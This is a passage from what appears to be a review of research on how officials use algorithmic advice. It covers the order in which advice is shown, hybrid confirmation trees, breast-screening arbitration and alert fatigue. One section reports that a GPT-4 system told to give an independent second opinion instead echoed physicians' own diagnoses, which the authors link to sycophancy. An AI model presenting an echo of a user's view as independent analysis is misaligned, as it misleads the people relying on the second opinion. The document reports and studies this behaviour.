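Suppose a caseworker working alone and a tool each assess the same 100 yes-or-no claims. Both are right on 76 and both are wrong on 4. Only the tool is right on 16, and only the caseworker is right on 4. The caseworker alone would be right 80 times and the tool 92 times. If the caseworker follows the tool in half of the 20 disagreements, without being able to tell good advice from bad, this corrects 8 mistakes and causes 2, for 86 right decisions. If forming a view before seeing the output cuts that share to a quarter, following the tool corrects 4 mistakes and causes 1, for 83. Overreliance falls from 2 cases to 1, but underreliance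 rises from 8 to 12.

The result reverses if the caseworker is the more accurate of the two, as the last column shows.

| Share of disagreements in which the caseworker follows the tool | Right decisions if the tool is more accurate (92 against 80) | Right decisions if the caseworker is more accurate (92 against 80) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 92 |
| A quarter | 83 | 89 |
| Half | 86 | 86 |
| All | 92 | 80 |

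For officials who cannot tell good advice from bad, the rule is:

change in accuracy = share of disagreements followed × (tool's accuracy − official's accuracy)

So a workflow that makes such officials follow the tool less helps only when they are more accurate than the tool. Judgement-first could also help by making officials more selective about which advice they follow. If the caseworker in the first example still followed half of the good advice but only a quarter of the bad, the total would be 87, compared with 86 under advice-first, even though the tool is more accurate than the caseworker. If an experiment reports only how often people followed wrong advice, readers can't tell whether people became more selective or less willing to follow advice in general.

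### Early experiments and the idea of cognitive forcing

Much of the case for having officials judge first comes from experiments with members of the public. Buçinca and colleagues tested the approach in 2021 as a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before they can rely on a quick answer. As Agudo and colleagues describe the experiment, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and choose a replacement. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its suggestion performed better and followed it less than people who saw it first, although it influenced both groups to some extent. Other forcing functions included giving the output only on request and making people wait for it. However, according to Fogliato and colleagues, such steps can lower people's trust in the tool and their willingness to work with it.

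Two other early experiments found smaller benefits or none. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they gave an estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it, but Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. In a similar experiment in 2021, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton detected no anchoring and no difference in performance between showing the algorithm's estimate before and after participants made their own.

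### Wrong advice about guilt

Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments designed to resemble the public-sector workflow. In the first, 150 people recruited in Spain read seven witness statements for each of three criminal cases. The statements pointed to guilt or innocence, and participants rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly.

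Every participant answered twice, once with the AI's assessment on screen, which they could confirm or modify, and once giving their own judgement with the assessment hidden. The advice-first group (76 people) gave the AI-assisted answer first, and the judgement-first group (74 people) gave it second.

On the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the judgement-first group judged correctly before seeing the advice, compared with 36.8% of the advice-first group. The gap therefore measures the harm done by wrong advice rather than the difference between the results of the two workflows. Agudo and colleagues nevertheless take it as support for asking people for their judgement first.

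After the judgement-first group saw the wrong advice, the share with the right answer fell to 43.2%. These were their final answers. In the advice-first group, 36.8% of final answers were right, and chance could easily explain a gap of 6.4 percentage points between groups of this size. Agudo and colleagues compare the groups' AI-assisted answers instead, 43.2% against 34.2%, and also find no significant difference.

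Only 10 people in the judgement-first group and 15 in the advice-first group adopted the wrong assessment outright. The scale had three options, so the others who didn't give the right answer with AI assistance, 32 and 35 people respectively, must have chosen "medium". Wrong advice mostly left participants undecided. That can still matter in a real case, for instance if a prison supervises medium-risk inmates more closely than low-risk ones.

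The second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases (three with wrong advice) and a scale from 0 to 100 for people's own judgements. When the witness statements indicated innocence, the average guilt rating was 18.1 among people who had not yet seen the wrong advice and 28.2 among those who had. When the statements indicated guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8 respectively. Wrong advice moved judgements by about 10 points in either direction. In the AI-assisted step, however, 31.3% of the judgement-first group and 29.5% of the advice-first group were right about all three cases with wrong advice, so recording a view first again did almost nothing to protect people from it.

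Right advice had much less effect in the second experiment, and Agudo and colleagues suggest that it may be less beneficial than it seems. But the smaller effect could be due to the materials, because the researchers had removed the ambiguous witness statements to make the correct verdicts obvious, which left right advice little to add. The first experiment included two cases with ambiguous statements, and 63.2% of people who had seen right advice judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of people who had not.

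### Veterinary radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Participants in these experiments had no relevant expertise, whereas Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company, on a task close to their daily work. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. A model gave its confidence in each finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the model's output together with the image, and eight recorded their findings before seeing it.

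Final answers matched the model's for 91% of findings in the advice-first group and 89% in the judgement-first group (p = 0.04). The difference is small because most findings were absent from most images, and both the model and the radiologists could identify them as absent. The difference was larger for findings that the model flagged, of which the advice-first group reported 71% as present and the judgement-first group 65%.

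The clearest evidence of influence comes from findings just either side of the 60% threshold, where the model's confidence was nearly the same but only some had a triangle:

| Model's confidence | Triangle shown | Reported as present, advice-first | Reported as present, judgement-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

The advice-first figure jumps by 28 percentage points at the threshold and the judgement-first figure by 15. The judgement-first radiologists answered before any triangles appeared and changed very few answers afterwards, so their jump must mostly reflect differences in the images. The extra 13 points in the advice-first group are a reasonable estimate of the triangle's effect.

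The judgement-first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers. When their first answer differed from the model's, they switched about 5% of the time. Asking for their judgement first therefore had nearly the same effect as not showing them the model's output, although the model was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). The advice-first group was only slightly better, at 91%, because it also followed the model's mistakes. Among the findings on which radiologists usually agree, the advice-first group was right more often than the judgement-first group when the model was right (96% against 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

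With 19 participants, the study was too small to detect differences in accuracy of this size, so it does not rule out an effect of order on accuracy. A later breakdown by severity found that order made little difference for flagged findings that need immediate care (67% against 65%) and more for the rest (76% against 65%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may put more effort into the critical findings. They had not planned this comparison, but it is plausible that people search less where a mistake does less harm.

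Recording a view first did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But it felt slower to the judgement-first radiologists, who gave the AI an average of 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 in the advice-first group. They also found the output useful for fewer images (17%, compared with 36%) and treated disagreement with the model less as a warning. When they reported a finding that the model had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the advice-first group.

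### Physicians who thought aloud

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) had physicians think aloud while diagnosing cases. The physicians received AI advice together with the clinical information, after making an initial diagnosis, or not at all. Those who received it after an initial diagnosis had the best accuracy and calibration (how well confidence matches correctness), and those who received none had the worst.

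The recorded thoughts help explain why. Physicians who had to diagnose before seeing the advice processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the reasoning behind the advice. They were better at distinguishing right advice from wrong and gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. In terms of the earlier example, diagnosing first made them more selective, which can improve decisions even when the tool is more accurate than its users.

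The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, rejected nearly all advice that contradicted them. One likely reason is that Yin and colleagues' physicians received reasoning they could check against the case, whereas the radiologists received only a percentage and a triangle. The radiologists also had 33 answers to review for every image, which makes it tempting to leave finished answers alone. Thinking aloud may also have made contradictions harder for the physicians to dismiss than for radiologists clicking through a list. All three groups of physicians thought aloud, though, so this can't by itself explain why one group did best.

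### A second opinion that repeated the first

With a language model, the order can change the output itself. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to work alongside physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Seventy US physicians diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

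The 27 physicians in the advice-first group pasted the case into the system and could use its analysis from the start. The 43 in the judgement-first group worked out their own answers with ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted in the case and those answers. The system was supposed to analyse the case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's, and comment on both. The physicians then kept or revised their answers.

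| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Judgement-first, final answers | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Judgement-first, answers before AI | 75% | not given separately |
| AI alone | 87% | not applicable |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median of 89.5%, rounded. The 3-point difference between the two workflows was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The 57-second difference in time was not significant either. It grew to 92 seconds when they excluded six physicians in the judgement-first group who had not followed the instructions, for example by leaving out their own answers.

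The advice-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most directly (p = 0.026). The p-value overstates the strength of this evidence because the test treated every case as independent, although each physician completed about four, and because this score was one of several secondary outcomes.

The judgement-first group's scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Some of the rise could come from the second look itself, as no group got a second look without AI for comparison. Even so, these physicians were far more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists were.

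The researcher running the sessions noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analyses resembled what the physicians had just typed. To check this, Everett and colleagues compared 29 judgement-first cases with 29 advice-first cases based on the same patient descriptions. In 48% of the judgement-first cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. In the advice-first cases, where the AI had not seen any physician's answers, its list included all three of a comparable physician's diagnoses only 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

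A language model generates its answer from all the text it has received, and an instruction to ignore part of that text does not remove it. Everett and colleagues had told the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's input, but that input was already in the text it had received. They connect the echo to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which researchers have linked to training that rewards the answers people prefer.

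The echo undermines the purpose of a second opinion, because a physician who suspects the wrong disease and then finds it in the AI's list may take this as confirmation, even though the AI listed it because of the physician's own guess. It also makes the workflows harder to compare. A conventional image classifier gives the same output for an X-ray whatever the radiologist has written, so only the person's use of the output can differ. In this trial, the judgement-first physicians may also have received less useful output. The system failed to show the promised comparison of the two analyses in 10% of their cases.

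An office could keep the model from echoing the official's view by sending it only the case file and storing its analysis before that view enters the system. The official would still record a view before seeing the output. A trial of this arrangement could measure how the order affects officials, separately from any effect on the model's output.

### A simulated welfare office without people

*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* (2026) reports a simulation in which four open-source language models, standing in for officials, made 16,070 welfare-eligibility decisions. The models either formed a provisional assessment before seeing an algorithm's recommendation or saw the recommendation first. In routine cases, they corrected the algorithm's errors less often when the recommendation came first, by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points depending on the model.

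As the paper states, these numbers do not estimate how caseworkers would behave. Everett and colleagues' trial showed that a language model can be drawn towards an answer in its prompt even when told to disregard it, and the large effect in the simulation may come from the same tendency. Some of the simulation's results also depend on the assumptions in its equations for how reviewers allocate attention and update their trust.

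Its most useful contribution is a hypothesis about how dependence develops. When the algorithm became more accurate on routine cases, the reviewers came to depend on it more in unusual ones, but only if they saw its recommendation first. A caseworker might similarly learn from hundreds of ordinary wage earners that the tool is reliable, then trust it with an applicant whose income comes from irregular gig work, where it is less accurate. The experiments with people described here covered only a few cases or a few dozen images, so such habits had little time to form.

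### Officials who already have a view

An official can form a view even when the workflow doesn't require one. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers short scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officers had to choose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of the places.

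Selten and colleagues had interviewed officers to learn which place they would expect to be right. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually escape by fast car on a motorway, so a place near the motorway fitted the officers' intuition. Across 294 completed scenarios, officers rated the trustworthiness of recommendations that fitted their intuition at about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.9 for those that didn't. Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

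Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow advice that confirms what they already think. That is probably true, but many of these officers may have chosen the same place without the advice, so their agreement doesn't show that it influenced them. The experiment originally included a group that received no recommendation, which would have shown how many officers chose that place on their own, but the researchers left this group out of the analysis because it did not test their hypotheses. Their claim that officers trust only confirming advice is also too strong, because trust in contradictory advice was still above the middle of the scale.

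The study is relevant because the officers never recorded a provisional view. They received the recommendation as part of the scenario, so the workflow was advice-first, but training and experience had already given them an expectation. An experienced official can form a view within seconds of reading what kind of case it is, so delaying the output may change less for them than for a beginner.

### Why the results differ

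The relative accuracy of the tool and the official explains part of the disagreement. The model was more accurate than the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study, and the AI scored higher than unaided physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial. Advice-first did slightly better on average in both, which would be expected if judgement-first mainly makes people follow the tool less. Experiments that focus on wrong advice favour judgement-first by design, because people always do better to follow wrong advice less.

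Relying too little on a good tool can leave mistakes uncorrected. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which compares showing people advice with combining separate human and machine judgements, found that participants tended to keep their first answers whether or not the AI was right. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the participant was initially wrong, and participants switched in only 34% of those. About 14 in every 100 decisions therefore stayed wrong even though the participant had seen the right answer.

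In one experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants saw advice only when it contradicted their first answer. When the advice was wrong, it contradicted a correct first answer 74.4% of the time, and participants kept that answer in 83.9% of these cases. When the advice was right, it contradicted the first answer 10.6% of the time, and participants switched in 59.2% of these cases. Participants therefore abandoned about 12 correct answers per 100 cases in which the advice was wrong, and corrected about 6 wrong answers per 100 cases in which it was right. At those rates, showing the advice improves accuracy only if it is right at least two-thirds of the time. Participants were selective about which advice they followed, but their overall performance did not differ significantly from that of participants who saw the advice in every case.

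An office could find out which situation it is in by having caseworkers record provisional views on a few hundred claims that it later checks in full. It could then compare the caseworkers' accuracy with the tool's for each type of claim. It may find that the tool is more accurate for wage earners and caseworkers are more accurate for the self-employed. In that case, showing the output first for wage earners and later for the self-employed might work better than using the same order for every claim.

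The effect of expertise is harder to predict. Experts are more likely to be right when they disagree with a tool, so letting them work undisturbed should do less harm. But they may find it harder to accept a correction. *The Devil's Advocate*, an experiment with 30 experienced physicians in rehabilitation medicine, starts from the premise that late advice makes contradictions more obvious and threatens the professional identity of senior experts in particular. The veterinary radiologists' 5% switching rate is consistent with that premise, but equally consistent with a simple reluctance to reopen 33 answers.

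Other experts move much further. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts who had already made an independent assessment moved about halfway to the AI's figure, with an average weight of advice of 0.51. They moved whether or not the advice would improve their assessment, and they gave it more weight under time pressure. The type of answer may matter more than the profession. A pathologist can revise a numerical estimate by a few points without rejecting the original judgement, whereas a radiologist who changes "absent" to "present" has to reverse it.

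Writing down the provisional view could also matter. A written view is harder to forget or to adjust quietly once the output appears. Writing it down could also make the official more reluctant to change it, especially if a supervisor can see the change. None of these experiments compared a written view with one that people only formed in their heads, so they cannot separate the benefit of thinking first from the drawback of having committed to an answer. A trial could separate the two by hiding the output for the same length of time in both groups and asking only one group to write down a view.

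Asking officials to record a view before they see the output may work less well outside the laboratory because of the time it takes. The largest estimate from Everett and colleagues' trial, 92 seconds per case, would add 46 minutes to a day of 30 claims. Caseworkers with a backlog could save most of that time by entering "no problem found" after a glance and waiting for the tool's answer. The log would then show a judgement-first workflow, even though the caseworker had barely formed a view before the output arrived.

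Knowing how often a tool is wrong might also change the effect of order. Agudo and colleagues did not tell participants the error rate, because officials who use such systems usually don't know it. In *Anchor-In-The-Loop*, Suffel (2026) describes a planned experiment with repeated forecasts that varies both the order and whether people receive warnings about the system's accuracy.

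## Combining separate human and machine judgements without showing the advice

In a judgement-first workflow, an official who disagrees with the output still has to decide whether to change their judgement, and the experiments on order suggest that many people do this poorly. An office can remove that step by never showing officials the output. A fixed rule then combines the official's judgement with the model's separate output.

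### The hybrid confirmation tree

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple rule of this kind. An official and a model each answer the same yes-or-no question. If they agree, that answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second official decides the case. Every outcome is therefore one that at least one person chose.

In the housing benefit example, a caseworker reads the payslips and the lease and concludes that the income figure is right. The model classes it as wrong based on the same documents. The caseworker never learns this, and the system passes the file to a colleague, who makes the final decision.

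Let pH be the share of cases that an official gets right and pAI the share that the model gets right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one says nothing about whether the others will make it too. Then:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)pH + (1 − pH)pAI·pH

The first term covers cases that the first official and the model both get right. The second term covers cases where the model is wrong and the second official agrees with the first. The third term covers cases where the first official is wrong and the second official agrees with the model. With pH = 0.7 and pAI = 0.8, the terms are 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, so the tree is right in 82.6% of cases. The office needs a second official only when the first official and the model disagree, which happens in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases.

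That beats the official (70%) and the model (80%) alone. It also beats a majority vote of three officials, which would be right 78.4% of the time. Even if the third official votes only when the first two disagree, the majority vote would use an average of 2.42 people per case, compared with 1.38 for the tree.

The formula can be rewritten as pH² + 2pH(1 − pH)pAI. When both officials would be right, the decision is right whatever the model answers, and when they would disagree, the model's answer decides the outcome. The tree is therefore a majority vote among two officials and a model, with voting stopped as soon as two of them agree. If errors are independent, the tree is more accurate than a single official whenever the model is right more than half the time. With officials who are right 70% of the time, it is more accurate than the model alone only if the model's accuracy is below about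 84.5%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the tree would be right 86.8% of the time.

Hiding the output prevents anchoring, but the output still influences decisions. In the example, the second official sides with the model against the first in 21% of cases, all of which would have kept the first official's answer without the model. This corrects 16.8 mistakes per 100 cases and causes 4.2 new ones.

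### The comparison with ordinary advice

*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with showing people the model's answer, using ten datasets from earlier experiments. The datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The researchers took answers people had given without advice, paired up people who had judged the same case, and calculated what the tree would have decided. They did not run the tree as a live workflow.

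The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although in four of them the interval around the difference included zero. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The two approaches handled disagreement very differently:

| First disagreement | Right in the end, with ordinary advice | Right in the end, with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, person wrong (21% of cases) | 34% | 71% |
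| Model wrong, person right (13% of cases) | 80% | 47% |

(In four of the datasets, nobody judged the same cases with and without advice, so the researchers inferred the advice figures by comparing groups.)

Out of 100 cases, the tree corrects about 15 mistakes and causes about 7, a net gain of 8. Ordinary advice corrects about 7 and causes fewer than 3, a net gain of 4 or 5. The tree's second person was only slightly more selective about when to follow the model than people who saw advice. The second person sided with the model 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a gap of 18 points. For people who saw advice, the figures were 34% and 20%, a gap of 14 points. Most of the gain came from following the model more often, which helped because the model was right in 77% of cases.

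When the model was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. The tree could therefore improve accuracy on average while reducing it for some claimants. If a model often misjudges people with irregular income, they would be better off with a caseworker who saw its output and could dismiss it.

The tree also used a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while ordinary advice always used one person. An office that can afford a second official could instead show the output to the first and send cases to the second when the first still disagrees with it. *Beyond AI advice* did not test that arrangement, so it cannot separate the benefit of hiding the output from the benefit of a second person.

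The result depends heavily on who the second person is. In the datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate third of participants did 17 points better than with ordinary advice when paired with someone from the most accurate third, but about a point worse when paired with someone from their own group. The researchers suggest using senior staff as tie-breakers. Because the tree is a majority vote, swapping the two people would produce the same decisions, so putting the expert second saves the expert's time without reducing accuracy. This holds only if the expert judges the case as independently as the first person did.

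### When people and models make the same mistakes

The independence assumption fails in most real data. In the figures above, the second person was right 71% of the time when the model was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. If errors were independent, these rates would be equal. Cases that mislead a model tend to mislead people as well. A well-forged payslip, for example, might mislead both.

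In the extreme case where the second official always reached the same conclusion as the first, the tree would return the first official's answers. Accuracy in the worked example would drop from 82.6% to 70%, even though a second official would still read 38% of the cases.

Usually, though, people resemble each other more than they resemble a model. Berger and colleagues found this in five of the six datasets they examined, and it explains why a model can add more than another person would. In all six, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But the model alone was more accurate than the tree in all six, so the argument for using the tree on those tasks depends on a reason other than accuracy for having a person choose every outcome, such as accountability.

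In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul, again by recombining answers that specialists had already given. With the model as one of the two first readers, each image needed an average of 1.02 to 1.11 human readings, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 when two specialists read each image and a third settled disagreements. Accuracy did not differ significantly for diabetic retinopathy and blocked retinal veins, on which the specialists nearly always agreed.

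The specialists agreed less about macular degeneration, and the results for that disease depended on which two worked with the model. The tree found between 84.2% and 95.0% of cases, compared with 84.5% for the specialists without the model. It corrected 64% to 94% of the model's 358 false alarms but recovered only 2 to 20 of the 67 cases the model had missed. In each of the remaining missed cases, at least one of the two specialists had also missed the disease. When the first specialist had missed it, that answer matched the model's, so nobody reviewed the case again.

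The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The specialists' own labels were the starting point for the correct answers, so an image that all three called healthy counted as healthy even if the model had spotted something real. (Two of the four authors work for the company that makes the model.)

The tree also does badly when people can barely do the task. In one of the ten datasets, participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and were right 51% of the time without help, while the model was right 87% of the time. The tree needed a second opinion in 49% of cases, and that opinion was little better than chance. The tree still beat the basic form of advice by 6.7 points. But participants who saw the model's answer and learned how accurate the model was did 6 points better than the tree, presumably because they had a good reason to defer to the model.

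### Arbitration in breast screening

Many breast-screening programmes already combine separate judgements from two readers of each mammogram. If they disagree, further readers decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, a step called *arbitration*. Some programmes arbitrate every proposed recall. A model can replace one of the two readers. This differs from the MASAI design, in which radiologists had the software's support while reading.

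Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two English screening centres. They kept the first reader's original decision, replaced the second reader with a model from Google, and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. The same readers also arbitrated cases from the original pairs of human readers, making 8,732 arbitrations in all. Unlike the studies that recombine old answers, this one shows how people arbitrate when one of the conflicting answers comes from a model.

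After arbitration, the workflow with the model detected 49.2% of cancers and the one with two human readers detected 48.0%. These percentages are low because the total includes cancers found up to 39 months later. Specificity was 96.8% with the model and 96.5% with two human readers. On both measures, the workflow with the model met the study's test for being no worse than standard practice.

The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the model's 3,124 wrong recalls, which largely explains why specificity held up. They also overruled 93 correct recalls, nearly all for cancers that the original screening had missed and doctors found later. These are the cases where a model could help most. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the model had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that emerged between screening rounds, about twice the share that two human readers flagged (15.4%). Arbitration removed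 most of this advantage, reducing the shares to 8.8% with the model and 5.9% with two human readers.

Some of that loss may be unavoidable. Warren and colleagues could compare locations in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the model had marked the wrong place. In these 36 cases, the model was right about the woman by luck or for reasons nobody could see, and an arbitrator who found nothing at the marked spot had good grounds to dismiss it.

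The arbitrators saw the model's marks on the images and the first reader's opinion on paper. Those two judgements were made separately, but the arbitrators had to weigh them as advice, with the usual difficulty of telling good advice from bad. In the tree in *Beyond AI advice*, the second person saw neither earlier judgement, so that study's results may not carry over to offices where the tie-breaker sees both judgements and who or what made them.

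A live Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, raises the same concern. Two radiologists and a model each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and any examination that one of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. Replacing one of the two radiologists with the model would have found at least as many cancers, with a ratio of 1.04 according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But the discussion treated the flags unequally, as Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*:

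| Flagged only by | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| The model | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |

The model's flags led to a third as many recalls but twice as many detected cancers. The low recall rate may reflect underreliance, or it may reflect how many radiologists had already passed the examination. Two had passed each one that only the model flagged, whereas only one colleague had passed an examination that one radiologist flagged. The 22% also doesn't prove that the group dismissed real cancers, because it may have recalled the few women who had cancer and correctly cleared the rest. Finding out would require following the women who weren't recalled, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* notes that the researchers planned to do this.

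The German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives a better idea of how much human and machine errors overlap, because its radiologists could not see the model's result until the consensus meeting. Of the 115 cancers found, 10 were flagged only by the model, and the model missed 13. It caught 13 of 14 lobular cancers, compared with 7 for an average radiologist, but 8 of 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 10 for an average radiologist. One radiologist and the model would together have flagged 96.5% of the cancers, compared with 91.3% for two radiologists. The difference was not statistically significant, and cancers missed by both the radiologists and the model are not counted.

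Replacing a reader also moves work to arbitration. In Warren and colleagues' study, first and second readings fell by 50% but arbitrations rose by 53%. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by about 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Even a large reduction in reading time may free up few staff. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, found that halving screen reading had only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because reading one examination takes 30 to 60 seconds and radiologists have many other duties.

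A much larger trial, EDITH, began in England in November 2026. It will run at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will include nearly 700,000 women and test whether AI can replace one of the two readers, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026).

### Does it matter that the other reader was an AI?

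In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) varied whether readers knew the source of a flag, which none of the studies above did with arbitrators. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, with a first reader's marks already on the images. The marks came at random from either a model or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which was also randomised. All marks were plain boxes, so their style did not reveal the source.

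Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who the first reader was and 13.6% when they didn't (p = 0.029). The abstract presents this as the effect of learning that the first reader was an AI, but the results section describes it as the effect of learning the first reader's identity, whether AI or human. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that disclosure made second readers more critical, but weaker evidence that they became more critical because the first reader was identified as an AI.

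A separate analysis compared first readings that were equally right or wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the model. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this to greater scrutiny of the model, but its mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless masses.

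Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the model had correctly marked, and none that a radiologist had correctly marked. They knew the mark came from the model in seven of the 13 cases. If distrust of AI had caused the dismissals, well over half should have come when readers knew the source. The cause is more likely to be something about the marks or the tumours, which were mostly small and faint.

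Final accuracy in this study was still lower when the model read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the model raised more false alarms than the second readers could remove.

### What a public office would need

Whether the tree saves or adds work depends on how many people decide each case now. Screening programmes save time because they already use two readers. A welfare office with 10,000 claims and one caseworker per claim would need 13,800 readings at the disagreement rate in the worked example, an increase of 38%. Berger and colleagues advise such organisations to adopt the tree only if the mistakes it prevents cost more than the extra readings. Adopting it is easier to justify for decisions to stop a family's benefits than for routine changes of address.

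The office would also need to know how often its staff and its model make the same mistakes. It could learn this from the same fully checked sample of claims that helps it choose between advice-first and judgement-first, which would also show what decision the tree would have produced for each type of claimant. The rule as it stands requires a yes-or-no question whose answer someone can eventually check, such as whether an income figure is correct. It does not fit the question of how much support a disabled applicant needs. Berger and colleagues expect the approach to extend to open-ended problems, but they have not tested this.

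To keep the judgements separate, the first official must not see the output, or a queue or colour code based on it. A language model must not receive the official's notes, given how readily GPT-4 echoed physicians' answers. The second official should receive the file without the first official's decision, because anyone who knows that decision and that the model's answer differed from it can work out what the model answered.

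Claims on which the first official and the model agree also need checking. In the worked example, both are wrong in 6 of every 100 claims, and the number would probably be higher in practice because they would tend to err on the same claims. The office could mix a random sample of agreed claims into the second officials' queue. This would reveal some shared mistakes and make it harder for second officials to tell which claims are disputed.

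Finally, someone has to choose the model's threshold, the score above which it outputs "refuse". If the threshold is so high that the model never outputs "refuse", both officials must vote to refuse a claim, and if it is so low that the model always does, one official's vote is enough. Berger and colleagues present this as an advantage because an office can decide which kind of mistake it would rather make. But since a technical setting can change how many officials it takes to refuse a claim, the choice should belong to whoever is responsible for the benefit, not to the software supplier.

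## Alerts, on-request access and workload

An office that shows officials the output must also decide how to draw their attention to it. A warning that an income figure has a 70% chance of being wrong can appear in a corner of the caseworker's screen, appear only when the caseworker clicks a button, or prevent the caseworker from saving the file until they respond. The choice matters most when staff are busy, because reading an output takes time away from other cases.

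### Four ways to deliver the same output

*Passive delivery* leaves it to the official to look at the output. The simplest version always shows the score on screen to anyone who opens a file, which takes almost no time. But people easily stop noticing a display that looks much the same in every case, and those who do notice it may anchor on the score before they have read anything else.

An office can instead show the score only when staff click a button. Staff who don't need the score lose no time, and those who click usually have a question in mind. But a caseworker who is confident and wrong has no reason to click. Frequent use also doesn't prove that the score influences decisions. In the western US county, child protection teams opened their score more often over time while its effect faded.

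*Active delivery* puts the output in front of the official. A pop-up that caseworkers must close before saving a file reaches nearly all of them, but it takes their attention each time it appears, including when it is wrong. It fails when they learn to close it unread. This tendency to stop attending to alerts after seeing many that did not matter is called *alert fatigue*.

The system can also use a judgement-first workflow, in which it waits for the caseworker's entry and shows an alert only if the model's classification differs. For example, an alert appears if the caseworker marks the income figure as correct and the model classes it as wrong, but not if both class it as wrong.

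An alert that appears only when the official and the model disagree cannot help when both make the same mistake. In the experiment that tested such alerts in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, about a quarter of the AI's wrong answers matched participants' first answers and so produced no warning. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong answer in 2.8% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when the same people had the advice on screen from the start. They accepted wrong advice less often when it appeared only after a disagreement, but the shared mistakes that produced no warning more than offset this.

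### The arithmetic of alert fatigue

Suppose 2% of claims contain a serious income error. A model flags 90% of the claims with an error (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 90% of those without one (its specificity). Among 1,000 claims, 20 have an error and the model flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 correct claims. The caseworker therefore sees 116 alerts, of which 18 are true:

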